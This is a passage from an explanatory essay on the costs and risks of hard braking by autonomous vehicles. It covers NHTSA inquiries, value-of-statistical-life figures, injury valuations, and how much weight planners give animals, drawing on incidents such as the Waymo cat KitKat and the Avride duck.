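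Cruise did not accept the regulator's conclusion. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists eight collisions that may be related to the fault, and states that the company filed the recall to resolve the inquiry. Cruise had told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. That may well be true, but a low rate doesn't show how dangerous each stop is. Besides false alarms about the road ahead, the recall report gives two other causes of the braking, both involving road users close behind the car, where a hard stop is most dangerous. The software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, and the sensors could lose precision at close range.

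NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing document on the four Zoox collisions, gives no total for hard-braking events, so readers cannot use it to calculate how often hard braking leads to a collision. Zoox's chronology for NHTSA describes the Las Vegas crash and another in San Francisco four days later. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle and crossed from one side of its lane to the other. The software wrongly predicted a collision, the vehicle braked hard, and the motorcycle hit it from behind.

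Across the two inquiries, seven of the fourteen crashes caused injury, and all seven involved a vulnerable road user. In the barrier example, the chance of an injury after a collision is about 22%. Fourteen crashes are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that the risk in the example would be higher if the vehicle behind, whose type is unspecified, were a motorcycle. A driverless car also has less control over the outcome when it is hit from behind. Waymo reports 42% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than human drivers would have, compared with 96% fewer at intersections.

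### Injuries without a collision

Hard braking can also injure people inside the car without a collision. In 2026, Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*, BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* and SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reported that sudden stops had injured test drivers at the two companies. The three articles count as one piece of evidence because they all rely on a single TechCrunch investigation, which drew on data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data* contains this kind of record. Employers submit their own accounts of work injuries each year, with details of individual cases since 2023.

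SlashGear counts at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. BGR reports that 11 of the 2025 cases came from Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo. In at least two incidents the car braked for no clear reason, and Zoox drivers described stops for nonexistent debris. Another driver hurt a hand when the steering wheel turned suddenly. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for the millions of miles its test fleet had covered.

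Zoox is right that a hard stop can be both harmful and correct. According to SlashGear, one Waymo test driver missed 175 days of work after the car braked hard for children in its path. Few people would want the car to have braked less, but the driver's injury still belongs in the calculation. The barrier example leaves such injuries out. They would matter as much as the collision risk there if one hard stop in 250 gave someone on board a minor injury. We can't tell from the OSHA records whether the true rate is close to that, because employers report injuries but not the number of hard stops. The records also don't cover paying passengers, who may be older or frailer than test drivers and are less likely to be watching the road.

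### How errors change the answer

False detections reduce the benefit of braking but not its risk. Suppose that of 10,000 barriers a fleet brakes for, only 1,000 exist, and driving on would have caused no damage in the other 9,000 cases. Braking then prevents $5 million of damage instead of $50 million, but causes just as many collisions and injuries. After subtracting the damage from those collisions, the average saving per stop falls from $4,920 to $420. A planner that treats every detected barrier as certain will keep braking as if each stop saved $4,920.

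Small probabilities are hard to check. Estimates are well calibrated if events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time, and few developers will have seen enough collisions to tell whether their estimates meet this standard. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of hard stops cause a collision, a tester would need about 1,500 hard stops in a row without one. Even Cruise's 7,632 events included only ten crashes, so the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 400.

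That average can also understate the risk in the cases that matter most to a planner. If only a tenth of Cruise's hard stops had a vehicle close behind, and all ten crashes came from that tenth, the collision rate for those stops would be 1.3%, ten times the overall rate and not far from the 2% in the barrier example. The planner needs the rate for the particular vehicle behind and its following distance, but the more precisely engineers define the situation, the fewer past cases they have to learn from.

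Simulation can supply more cases, but failures are so rare that random runs produce few of them. In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2021), Moss, Gupta and colleagues used a learning algorithm to search for the most likely ways for a simulated car to crash. This finds faults efficiently, but a search that steers toward crashes produces them more often than real traffic does, so engineers cannot use the share of its runs that end in a crash to estimate the chance of a crash on the road.

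Averaging collision speeds before calculating the risk can also underestimate it, because a few severe collisions can account for most of the serious injuries. Suppose that 95% of rear-end collisions change the car's speed by 7 mph, and the other 5%, in which a truck hits the car, change it by 30 mph. The average change is a little over 8 mph, for which Wang's formula gives each occupant a 0.14% chance of a serious or worse injury. Calculating the risk for each kind of collision and then averaging gives 0.44%, about three times as much, and the truck collisions account for three quarters of it. Moss and colleagues therefore report the worst case and the average over the worst small fraction of outcomes, as well as the expected cost. These two additional measures highlight rare disasters, but they depend on the part of the data with the fewest observations.

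In the barrier example, a tenfold error in the 2% collision chance changes the injury risk tenfold:

| True chance of a collision | Chance of a MAIS 1 injury | Chance of a MAIS 2 injury | Average saving from braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25,000 | $4,992 |
| 2% (the example's figure) | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,500 | $4,920 |
| 20% | 1 in 25 | 1 in 250 | $4,200 |

The saving hardly changes, because most of it comes from braking to avoid the $5,000 barrier collision. Over 10,000 barriers, however, the expected number of minor injuries ranges from 4 to 400, and the number of moderate injuries from fewer than one to 40. If a moderate injury again counts ten times as much as a minor one, the two options are equal when a minor injury is weighted at $6.24 million in the top row and $52,500 in the bottom row. Misjudging the collision chance by a factor of ten has nearly the same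 effect on the planner's choice as misjudging the value of every injury by a factor of ten.

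## Putting injuries and damage on one money scale

To compare a 1-in-250 chance of a minor injury with $4,920 of damage, a planner needs a dollar value for the injury. Economists usually start with the value of preventing a death, because there are many studies of fatal risk, and scale it down for injuries. They use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one death prevented. It is not the price of a known person's life, although the name suggests that and jurors may well understand it that way.

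### What wages and surveys reveal

Suppose two jobs are alike except that in one of them, one more worker in 10,000 dies each year and the pay is $1,420 a year higher. Ten thousand people in the riskier job together earn an extra $14.2 million a year, and on average one more of them dies. Their VSL is therefore $14.2 million, although each of them accepted only an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $1,420, and none agreed to die for the full sum.

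Jobs also differ in skill, industry and working conditions, so researchers have to separate the effects of these on pay from the effect of risk. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* notes that some studies follow people who change jobs, which keeps differences in taste between workers from distorting the result. All of these studies assume that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are. Studies of safety products face a further problem, since someone who buys a bicycle helmet may also care about its looks and comfort.

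In surveys, people state directly how much they would pay to reduce a risk. In the department's example, a person who would pay $1,000 to cut her annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000 has a VSL of $10 million. She should then be willing to pay $2,000 for a cut twice as large, but survey answers do not reliably rise in proportion to the risk reduction, so it is hard to know which answer to scale up to a VSL.

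In 2013 the department convened a panel of five economists, who advised it to use only recent wage studies based on a complete national count of deaths at work. The department found fifteen such studies, kept nine and averaged them to get $9.14 million in 2012 dollars. The nine estimates range from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million. The department rejected two others, at $21.7 million and $36.2 million, as implausibly high, and rejected none as too low. Including those two would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. W. Kip Viscusi, who wrote one of the two, also considered its estimate very high, so leaving it out is defensible. Still, the official figure depends partly on a judgement about which results to believe.

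The department updates the figure with a formula:

VSL now = VSL then × (prices now ÷ prices then) × (real incomes now ÷ real incomes then)^e

The exponent e is the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. The U.S. Department of Transportation sets it at 1, between an older estimate of about 0.55 and a newer one of 1.44. From 2012 to 2015, prices rose by 3.23% and real earnings by 1.79%, so the VSL became $9.14 million × 1.0323 × 1.0179, or $9.6 million. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the current value as $14.2 million for a base year of 2025.

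### From deaths to injuries

Few studies measure what people would pay to avoid injuries of different severities. The department instead uses ratings of how much healthy life each kind of injury takes away, counting a year in perfect health as 1 and death as 0. It averages the ratings within each MAIS level and expresses the average loss as a fraction of a death. A minor injury counts as 0.003 of a death, or about six weeks of healthy life for someone with 40 years to live, if later years count as much as earlier ones.

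Multiplying each fraction by $14.2 million gives the value of preventing one such injury. Dividing $5,000 by that value gives the break-even probability, the chance at which the injury's expected cost equals $5,000 of property damage.

| Worst injury | Fraction of VSL | Value | Break-even probability for $5,000 of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS 1 (minor) | 0.003 | $42,600 | 11.7% (1 in 9) |
| MAIS 2 (moderate) | 0.047 | $667,400 | 0.75% (1 in 133) |
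| MAIS 3 (serious) | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 0.34% (1 in 298) |
| MAIS 4 (severe) | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 0.13% (1 in 755) |
| MAIS 5 (critical) | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 0.059% (1 in 1,684) |
| MAIS 6 (fatal) | 1 | $14,200,000 | 0.035% (1 in 2,840) |

On these values, a planner should accept $5,000 of damage to avoid a 12% chance of a minor injury, but not to avoid a 10% chance. The value rises almost sixteenfold from minor to moderate injuries, the largest proportional jump on the scale. A planner that used one value for both would therefore greatly overvalue minor injuries and greatly undervalue moderate ones. Analysts apply one fraction to each injured person, based on the worst injury, rather than adding up that person's separate injuries.

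The table can also be used to check the weights in the Google patent, which treat a spoiled route as equal to a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. If every such collision were fatal, this would value the route at $7,100. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) gives applicants for federal road grants a value of $21.80 for an hour of a traveller's time. At that rate, a ten-minute detour for one passenger costs $3.63 and would justify a risk of death of only about 1 in 4 million. The patent's numbers are examples, but the gap shows why a developer should convert abstract points into money or injuries before approving them.

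The fractions are uncertain. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a study for NHTSA by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), gives a newer set that combines older ratings by physicians with follow-up data on injured people in several countries. Its fractions are 0.0043 for a minor injury, 0.0417 for a moderate one and 0.1828 for a serious one. The last would raise the value of preventing a serious injury from $1.49 million to $2.6 million. The newer set has the advantage of drawing on what happened to actual patients, but the data on those not admitted to hospital were too thin to use. The *Crash Cost Methodology* of FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, still uses the older fractions.

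### Medical bills, lost work and damaged property

A VSL reflects what people would give up for their own safety. In theory it already includes their take-home pay and the unpaid work they do at home, because they would lose both by dying. It leaves out most of the costs that fall on other people. Blincoe and colleagues estimate these for each injured person, in 2019 dollars:

| Cost to add | MAIS 1 | MAIS 2 | MAIS 3 | Death |
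|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | $2,210 | $13,269 | $69,345 | $17,289 |
| Police, fire and other emergency services | $106 | $228 | $486 | $1,060 |
| Insurance administration | $2,212 | $8,220 | $28,698 | $36,245 |
| Disruption at the workplace | $56 | $418 | $3,240 | $13,589 |
| Legal costs | $740 | $6,243 | $27,714 | $138,025 |
| Total | $5,324 | $28,378 | $129,483 | $206,208 |

An analyst should also add the tax that the injured person would have paid on lost earnings, since that money would have gone to other people. Blincoe and colleagues' totals for a death imply that this tax is about 13% of lost earnings, or $130,000. The analyst should not add the rest of the earnings or any of the lost household work to a full VSL, because that would count about $1.25 million twice for each death. FMCSA seems to make this mistake, since it says it adds economic costs that include lost productivity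 to the full VSL. Blincoe and colleagues subtract the overlap first.

These additions matter most for minor injuries, where they raise the value by about 13%, compared with 2% to 3% for a death. An error in the VSL itself would usually have a much larger effect.

Blincoe and colleagues define property damage to cover vehicles, cargo, roadways and anything else the crash damages, so the $5,000 in the barrier example has to include the barrier as well as the car. That is an ordinary sum for a collision. In 2018, insurers paid an average of $4,321 on policyholders' claims for damage to their own vehicles, and adding a typical $500 deductible brings that to $4,821.

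Traffic delay is a separate cost. Blincoe and colleagues put the delay, extra fuel and pollution at $2,591 per damaged vehicle in police-reported crashes that damage only property. A developer who takes a figure from a table of crash costs needs to know whether it includes such items. For example, the National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* gives $6,600 per vehicle for a damage-only crash in 2024, but some of its cost categories, such as lost productivity and administration, are not repair costs.

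### The barrier example in dollars

With these values, a short calculation is enough to choose between hitting the barrier and braking hard. The first column of figures below is for the original example, with a car behind. The second replaces the following driver with a motorcyclist, who has a 50% chance of a minor injury, a 20% chance of a moderate one and a 10% chance of a serious one if the two vehicles collide, whichever one runs into the other. All of these probabilities are illustrative, and the sums leave out the medical and other costs listed above.

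| If there is a collision | Car behind | Motorcycle behind |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Minor injury | 20% × $42,600 = $8,520 | 50% × $42,600 = $21,300 |
| Moderate injury | 2% × $667,400 = $13,348 | 20% × $667,400 = $133,480 |
| Serious injury | none | 10% × $1,491,000 = $149,100 |
| Cost of a collision | $25,868 | $307,880 |
| Expected cost of braking (2% of the line above) | $517 | $6,158 |
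| Cost of hitting the barrier | $5,000 | $5,000 |

With a car behind, the planner should brake, and changes to the injury estimates are unlikely to reverse that result. Every injury value would have to be more than eleven times as high, equivalent to a VSL of about $160 million, to make hitting the barrier the better choice. Tripling the chance of a minor injury raises the cost of braking to only $858. If one hard stop in 250 also gave a passenger a minor injury, that would add $170. An error in the estimated chance of a collision is more likely to change the decision. The break-even chance is 19%, so if the true chance were 20% rather than 2%, braking would cost $5,174 and the planner should hit the barrier.

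With a motorcycle behind, braking costs $1,158 more than hitting the barrier, so hitting the barrier becomes the better choice. A fleet that braked for ten thousand barriers in this situation would prevent about $49 million of damage but cause 200 collisions, with an expected 100 minor, 40 moderate and 20 serious injuries. The barrier's cost and the chance of a collision are the same in both cases, so the choice changes only because of who is behind.

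This second result is much less secure. It holds only if the VSL is above $11.5 million and the chance of a collision is above 1.6%. Blincoe and colleagues report that the department recommends testing values 40% above and below its central one, and over that range the cost of braking runs from $3,727 to $8,589. Using the newer injury fractions would raise the cost to $8,251. Including a 1% chance that a collision kills the rider, which the example leaves out, would add $2,840. But if hitting the barrier held up traffic as much as an average police-recorded crash, its cost would rise to nearly $7,600 and braking would again be cheaper. Adding the medical and other costs would not offset the delay, since they raise the motorcycle figure by only about $465, compared with $35 when a car is behind.

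The planner also has to recognise the motorcycle. If it can't identify the vehicle behind, it should average the costs of braking for a car and for a motorcycle, weighted by the probability of each. Braking remains the better choice until the probability of a motorcycle reaches about 80%. The threshold is this high because hitting the barrier saves only a little if the vehicle is a motorcycle, while braking saves $4,483 if it is a car.

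### Other countries' values

A choice this close can depend on which government's figures the developer uses. Britain's Department for Transport, using surveys instead of wages, valued preventing a road death at roughly £2 million in the early 2020s, a small fraction of the American figure. With a VSL of $3 million and the American injury fractions, braking in front of the motorcyclist would cost about $1,364, so the planner should brake.

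British motorcyclists are not injured more easily than those in the other country, and they do not mind injury less. Incomes differ between the two countries, but not by enough to explain such a wide gap, so much of it probably comes from the methods. A company that used one country's weights in another would also be applying the methods behind them. Using local figures is also awkward, because the same car would take more risks with people on one side of a border than on the other.

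### Objections to the VSL

Richer people can pay more for safety. With the department's exponent of 1, someone who earns twice as much has twice the VSL, so a planner that used individual values would leave more room for the wealthy. The department instead applies a single national value, whatever a person's age, income or way of travelling. This is a decision about fairness, since the wage studies find differences. A single value removes the bias within a country, but poorer countries will still tend to have lower values.

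Consent is a harder problem. The workers in the wage studies took dangerous jobs for extra pay, but the motorcyclist behind the braking car didn't agree to the risk and isn't paid for it. A defender of the VSL can reply that all road users impose small risks on each other and that everyone benefits from being able to travel. Governments also use a VSL to decide which safety measures to fund without asking each person who will go unprotected. This reply works when the risks roughly even out, but it is weaker if motorcyclists regularly bear the risk of hard stops that save money for robotaxi companies. A VSL can be used to estimate the size of that burden, but not to show that the company is justified in imposing it.

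Income limits what a person can pay to avoid a risk, but not what they can demand for accepting it. In surveys, people commonly ask for considerably more to accept a risk than they would pay to remove one of the same size. The department defines its VSL by willingness to pay but takes the number from wages, which are payments for accepting risk. In economic theory the two amounts are nearly equal for very small risks, but the motorcyclist's chance of serious injury, 1 in 500 per stop, is not that small. If riders have a right not to have others endanger them, the amount they would demand is the better measure. Doubling all the injury values to allow for this raises the cost of braking to about $12,200 with a motorcycle behind, where the change matters a great deal, but only to about $955 with a car behind, where it hardly matters.

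Goodall's warning applies when death is nearly certain. A VSL of several million dollars does not entitle anyone to kill a person by paying that sum, and rescuers do not consult it before digging for trapped miners. He suggests making the value of a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely. The straight-line scaling in the department's guidance has a similar limit, because it fails once the payment becomes a large part of a person's income. Someone who would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk would have to pay $142,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk, which most people could not afford.

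The problem also arises with non-fatal injuries. Under the table of injury values, a car could give someone a minor injury for certain to avoid doing $50,000 of damage to an object. Few people would accept that as a design. Goodall's remedy would prevent it if it covered injuries too, but it would undervalue small risks that a fleet takes many times. Suppose one manoeuvre carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of death and a fleet makes it a thousand times, while another happens once and kills somebody for certain. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but a value that rises steeply with probability would count the repeated risks, which are the easiest to overlook, as much less serious. A better rule would keep the value proportional to probability for small risks and forbid the planner to trade property against injury once the chance of injury passes some limit.

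### One value for all ages

A government can also vary the VSL by age. In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US regulator for household goods, issued guidance that doubled the value for people under 18 to about $26 million for use in testing its results. It withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026 and returned to one value for everybody.

The commission gave several reasons in its Federal Register notice (2026). The evidence came from only four surveys of stated preferences. Some covered unrepresentative groups, such as parents in Milan and Orlando, and none dealt with product safety. The value would also have halved on a person's eighteenth birthday. The commission worried about losing lawsuits, appearing to inflate the benefits of its rules, and departing from other agencies' practice. Its points about evidence are persuasive, since a researcher whose work it had relied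 on also called the ratio between children and adults uncertain. People may still value children's safety more than their own, but nobody has measured the difference well enough to use it.

A single value also simplifies planning, because the planner does not have to estimate a pedestrian's age to look up a weight. It may still need to leave a child more room, but it can account for this in the probability of a collision, since children are more likely to run into the road.

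The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further in January 2026, when it began assigning a money value of zero to the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, according to a news report excerpted in *Bloomberg* (2026), a media notice from the think tank Resources for the Future. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) describes this as replacing a VSL of about $11.7 million with nothing. That is true of the affected calculations, where a benefit without a money value adds nothing to the total, but the zero is not a new estimate of what people will pay for safety. A longer report from Resources for the Future (2026) found that the agency's arguments failed "even the most cursory scrutiny". In The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026), the legal scholar Caroline Cecot argues that the administration gives too little weight to human health.

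The U.S. Department of Transportation has not followed the EPA. In May 2025 it stopped recommending money values for carbon dioxide emissions and revised the rates at which grant applicants discount future benefits, but it kept the VSL. In its June 2026 training slides for applicants, the department multiplies expected deaths by $13.7 million, the VSL for a base year of 2024.

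## How much weight to give animals

Hitting a deer on a highway can kill the people in a car, while hitting a squirrel will barely mark the bumper. A planner should avoid the deer to protect the people, and the priority it gives to doing so can be based on expected injuries and repair costs, without deciding how much a deer's life matters. Braking for a squirrel would save only the animal, so that choice depends on how much weight the squirrel's life is given. A single penalty for hitting any animal would mix the danger to people with the harm to the animal, and would probably be too low for moose or too high for squirrels.

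### Deer, elk and moose

The Pew Charitable Trusts (2020) estimated that wildlife collisions in the United States injure about 26,000 people a year and kill one to two million deer, elk and other large animals. *Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions*, from the Center for Large Landscape Conservation, reports a similar number of injuries and at least 200 human deaths a year. That is roughly one person injured for every 40 to 80 large animals killed, and one human death for every 5,000 to 10,000. The center puts the average cost of injuries and property damage at $14,000 for a collision with a deer, $45,000 with an elk and $82,000 with a moose.

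These averages depend heavily on method. According to Huijser (2022), the direct costs in 2020 dollars were 2.12 times their 2007 values for deer and 2.69 times for moose. Consumer prices rose by only about a quarter over those years, so most of the increase must have other causes, such as higher repair bills or higher values for injuries and deaths. The national totals also don't fit the averages well. The center's total is $11 billion a year, but a million collisions at $14,000 each would already cost $14 billion.

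Suppose a deer stands where the barrier did, and hitting it costs $14,000 instead of $5,000. Braking costs $517 on average with a car behind and $6,158 with the motorcycle behind, so the planner should brake in both cases, even if it gives the deer's life no value. This assumes that braking prevents the car from hitting the deer and that not braking guarantees a hit. In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, Goodall (2014) describes a similar choice with a truck behind and points out that the deer may move on its own. If it has an even chance of leaping clear, driving on costs $7,000 on average, and braking in front of the motorcycle saves only $842.

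Speed change is a poor guide to the danger from a tall animal. A 4,000 lb car that hits a 150 lb deer at 60 mph loses about 2 mph, and one that hits a 1,000 lb moose loses about 12 mph. But a moose's body is higher than the hood of most cars, so the front of the car knocks away its legs and the body comes through the windshield. A planner that relied on an injury curve for collisions between cars would miss the danger of the body hitting the people inside.

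Road-safety agencies commonly advise drivers to brake for a deer but not to swerve. The evidence is mostly indirect. In a 2005 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Williams and Wells examined 147 fatal crashes with animals. Most of the deaths came after the first impact, when a motorcyclist fell or a car ran off the road. This suggests that losing control is more dangerous than hitting the animal, but Williams and Wells did not compare drivers who braked with drivers who swerved, and their data excluded anyone who swerved safely.

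An autonomous vehicle may also swerve better than a startled person, since it can check the next lane first. At the injury values from the barrier example, a swerve with a 1% chance of one serious injury has an expected cost of $14,910, slightly more than the cost of an average deer collision. Avoiding an average moose collision would justify up to a 5.5% chance of such an injury. The advice against swerving therefore makes more sense for deer than for moose, and the most sense for small animals.

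### A cat in place of the barrier

Now suppose the obstacle in the barrier example is a cat, and hitting it would do no damage to the car. On a money scale, the planner should brake with a car behind only if the cat's life counts for more than the $517 that braking costs on average. The threshold moves a good deal with the circumstances, and all of these figures are illustrative:

| Situation | What the cat's life must count for to justify hard braking |
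|---|---|
| Car behind, 2% chance of a collision | $517 |
| The same, but one stop in 250 also gives a passenger a minor injury | $688 |
| The same as the first row, but the cat would escape half the time anyway | $1,035 |
| Motorcycle behind, 2% chance of a collision | $6,158 |
| Car further behind, 0.2% chance of a collision | $52 |
| Nobody behind and nobody on board | almost nothing |

In the first situation, a fleet would cause about one minor injury for every 250 cats it saved. Some cat owners would accept that, but the drivers who ran into the braking cars might not.

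A planner can usually avoid choosing between hitting an animal and risking a rear-end collision by slowing gently, or by braking hard only when the road behind is clear. The weight it gives a cat's life makes a real difference only when a small animal is ahead, another vehicle is close behind and there is no time for a milder response.

### Prices, vet bills and wildlife

Market price gives the lowest value for most pets. An ordinary adult cat has almost no resale value, so a planner that used market price would not brake in the first situation but would brake for a pedigree kitten worth $1,500, a distinction few people would want it to make.

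An owner may value a pet at far more than its market price. In *Kimes v. Grosser* (2011), a California appeal court allowed a man to claim the reasonable cost of treating his cat, which someone had shot with a pellet gun. He had spent more than $30,000 on its care, although it had little market value. One devoted owner's bills don't show what a pet is worth to its owner on average. *Monetizing Bowser* (Carlson, Haeder and colleagues, 2020) estimated that average for dogs by asking American owners what they would pay for a vaccine that reduced their dog's risk of dying from canine flu. Dividing the amount they would pay by the reduction in risk, as economists do for the VSL, gave about $10,000 per dog.

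If a cat counted for that much, the planner would brake in every case in the table, including the one with the motorcycle. With motorcycles behind, a fleet would then cause about one serious injury for every 500 cats it saved. Many people would reject that result, and it is one reason to consider strict priority for human safety. The owner's willingness to pay is also a doubtful measure because it assigns no value to strays, the rider bears the risk, and the owner could have kept the cat indoors.

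For wild animals, economists can ask what people would pay to conserve a species even if they never see or hunt it. *Update and expansion of the WVC mitigation measures and their cost-benefit model* (2022), a study of ways to prevent wildlife collisions, adds these "passive use" values to the cost of a crash. Huijser reports that they raise the multiple for deer from 2.12 to 2.88. The same percentage increase on the $14,000 average gives one deer a conservation value of about $5,000, ten times the threshold for the cat.

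Such values depend on human interest in a species and reflect little about the individual animal. Most people would pay something to protect grizzly bears and nothing to protect rats, and the death of one duck hardly affects the survival of a common species. The Center for Large Landscape Conservation also counts lost hunting revenue as a cost of collisions, so part of the value it assigns to a deer comes from hunting.

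### Pets as property

American law generally treats a pet as its owner's property. If someone negligently kills it, the owner can usually recover its market value but, in most states, not damages for grief. In *Strickland v. Medlen* (2013), the Supreme Court of Texas refused to allow damages for the sentimental value of a family dog that a shelter had put down by mistake.

A company that set its weights by expected legal bills would therefore value most cats at far less than $517. In California, it would have a perverse reason to prefer killing a cat to injuring it, because it could be liable for an injured cat's surgery. It would give wild animals almost no weight, because they have no owner who could sue.

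Since 1990, Germany's civil code has stated that animals are not things, although property rules still apply to them unless another law provides otherwise. Under the code, the cost of treating an injured animal is not disproportionate merely because it far exceeds the animal's value. In practice, the German law resembles the California ruling more than its wording suggests, because the owner still receives the money and the animal has no claim of its own.

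Cruelty laws in both countries do protect animals directly. Owners may not torture their animals, although they may destroy other things they own. But these laws mostly concern deliberate or careless mistreatment, and they don't include a figure that a planner could use for an accidental death.

### Counting the animal's own interests

Prices, vet bills and conservation values measure how much animals matter to people. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that an animal's suffering also matters in itself, because pain is bad for whoever feels it, and that equal suffering should count equally, whatever the species. Animals' inability to reason or make promises doesn't justify excluding them, since infants can't do either and nobody would leave infants out of a cost function.

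Singer applied this view to driverless cars in an interview for *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024). He said the aim should be to minimise harm to all animals, human and nonhuman. He feared that programmers would favour people and their pets, but he would accept that as a compromise over ignoring other animals altogether. He also wanted experts and regulators to guide the decision, not the market alone.

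The cat's interests would justify braking even if they were heavily discounted. Suppose a person who dies loses 40 years of life and a cat loses 10. With a VSL of $14.2 million, about 13 hours of human life are worth $517. The planner should then brake if a year of the cat's life counts for more than about 1/7,000 of a year of a person's. With the motorcycle behind, the threshold is about 1/580. Anyone who gives cats direct weight but opposes braking in the first case must either discount their interests very steeply or object on other grounds.

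One such objection is that death may harm a cat less than these numbers imply. Singer himself has argued that a being without plans for the future loses less by dying, even if its pain counts fully. On that view, the planner should give more weight to avoiding painful injuries than to the years of life a cat loses. The planner would still have reason to brake, because a car often injures an animal without killing it at once.

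Philosophers who base morality on agreement, such as Peter Carruthers, deny that animals have direct moral claims, because animals cannot take part in an agreement. On this view, cruelty is wrong mainly because of what it shows about a person's character. A vehicle's planning software has no character, so the remaining reasons to spare a cat would be its owner's grief and the public's distress. Infants cannot take part in an agreement either. Carruthers argues that they must still be protected because a society that left some humans unprotected would be unstable, but this makes an infant's protection depend on how adults would react.

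The number of animals is a more practical difficulty. A fleet that braked hard for every frog, pigeon and moth would injure many people. Designers could give less weight to creatures that are less likely to feel pain, but scientists can't give precise probabilities, and the vehicle's planning software may have only a blurred shape from which to identify the animal.

These objections are good reasons to give animals a low weight, but they don't justify a weight of zero. A planner that gave a cat no weight would run it over on an empty street to save a passenger half a second. Singer's argument makes that hard to defend, but it doesn't establish how many cats' deaths should count for as much as one broken wrist.

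### Seeing an animal and deciding to avoid it

Waymo has described its approach only in general terms. David Margines, a director of product management there, told Berk that for large animals the company prioritises "reducing injury-causing potential" for people. For small ones, such as chipmunks and birds, its software accounts for the danger that braking or swerving can itself pose. Both statements are about human safety, and neither shows how much weight, if any, Waymo gives the animal. Margines's published remarks did not cover foxes, porcupines or animals that might be pets.

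When an autonomous vehicle kills an animal, the software may have failed to detect it, detected it too late to stop, or detected it in time and calculated that avoiding it was too risky. Only the third case depends on the weight given to the animal, so a death alone does not prove that the weight was low.

According to The Independent, a Waymo car with a human driver on board hit and killed a small dog that ran out from behind a parked car in San Francisco in May 2023. The car seems to have detected the dog too late. Waymo said that the system had correctly identified the dog but "was not able to avoid contact" (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*). If so, giving animals more weight would have helped only by making the car slow down beforehand near parked cars.

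The death of KitKat, a well-known shop cat, looks more like a failure to detect the animal. On October 27, 2025, the cat went under a driverless Waymo that was waiting for passengers in San Francisco. Waymo first said that the cat had "darted" beneath the car as it pulled away, but security footage showed that the cat had been there for about 25 seconds. Witnesses told Mission Local (2025) that it had sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds before that. A woman crouched by the front tire to coax it out. After she stepped back, the car drove off and ran over the cat.

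Waymo confirmed to The New York Times that its cars have no sensors underneath (*How Kit Kat Was Killed*, 2025). Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that autonomous vehicles lack "object permanence" and immediately lose track of anything that disappears beneath them. That claim is too broad, because tracking software can keep estimating the position of something it can no longer detect. But Waymo has not said publicly whether its software had detected the cat at all.

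A low weight on the cat's life is an unlikely explanation, because the car was standing still. At the $21.80 an hour that the U.S. Department of Transportation uses for travellers' time, waiting another 30 seconds would have cost one passenger about 18 cents. Almost any weight on a cat's life would have justified the wait if the software had detected the cat. The car waited until the woman was out of the way, but the law professor Matthew Wansley told The New York Times that the software probably could not recognise that someone looking under a car might signal a problem. Sensors under the car, or a way for bystanders to stop it, would protect cats better than a larger penalty for harming them.

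The duck that an Avride car killed in Austin in March 2026 is harder to classify. According to Avride's crash report to NHTSA (2026), the duck was lying in the road, and the car continued straight at 15 mph and hit it. The car was not damaged. The report does not state whether the software had detected the duck. Avride told Axios (*Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller*, 2026) that a human safety driver was at the wheel, who evidently did not stop the car either. A witness said that the car never slowed down.

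The software may have missed the duck, mistaken it for harmless debris, or recognised it and given it too little weight to stop. Avride's response does not show which of these happened. FOX 7 Austin's *Mueller residents upset after self-driving car runs over, kills duck* quotes the company as evaluating "specific technological solutions", which could mean better detection or a different penalty for hitting animals. Avride also stopped testing on certain streets nearby and gave its safety staff more guidance. Keeping cars away from a nesting area protects ducks in all three cases.

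On October 3, 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the Austin robotaxi service would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m., and said that the main problem it was trying to solve was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". In *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, Lambert (2026) explains that cameras need light and contrast, while lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses and works equally well in the dark. Tesla's cars have no lidar. Musk replied that cameras can see very well in the dark with the right AI processing, but in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, Potter notes that this describes what the software might achieve, not how the Austin fleet now performs.

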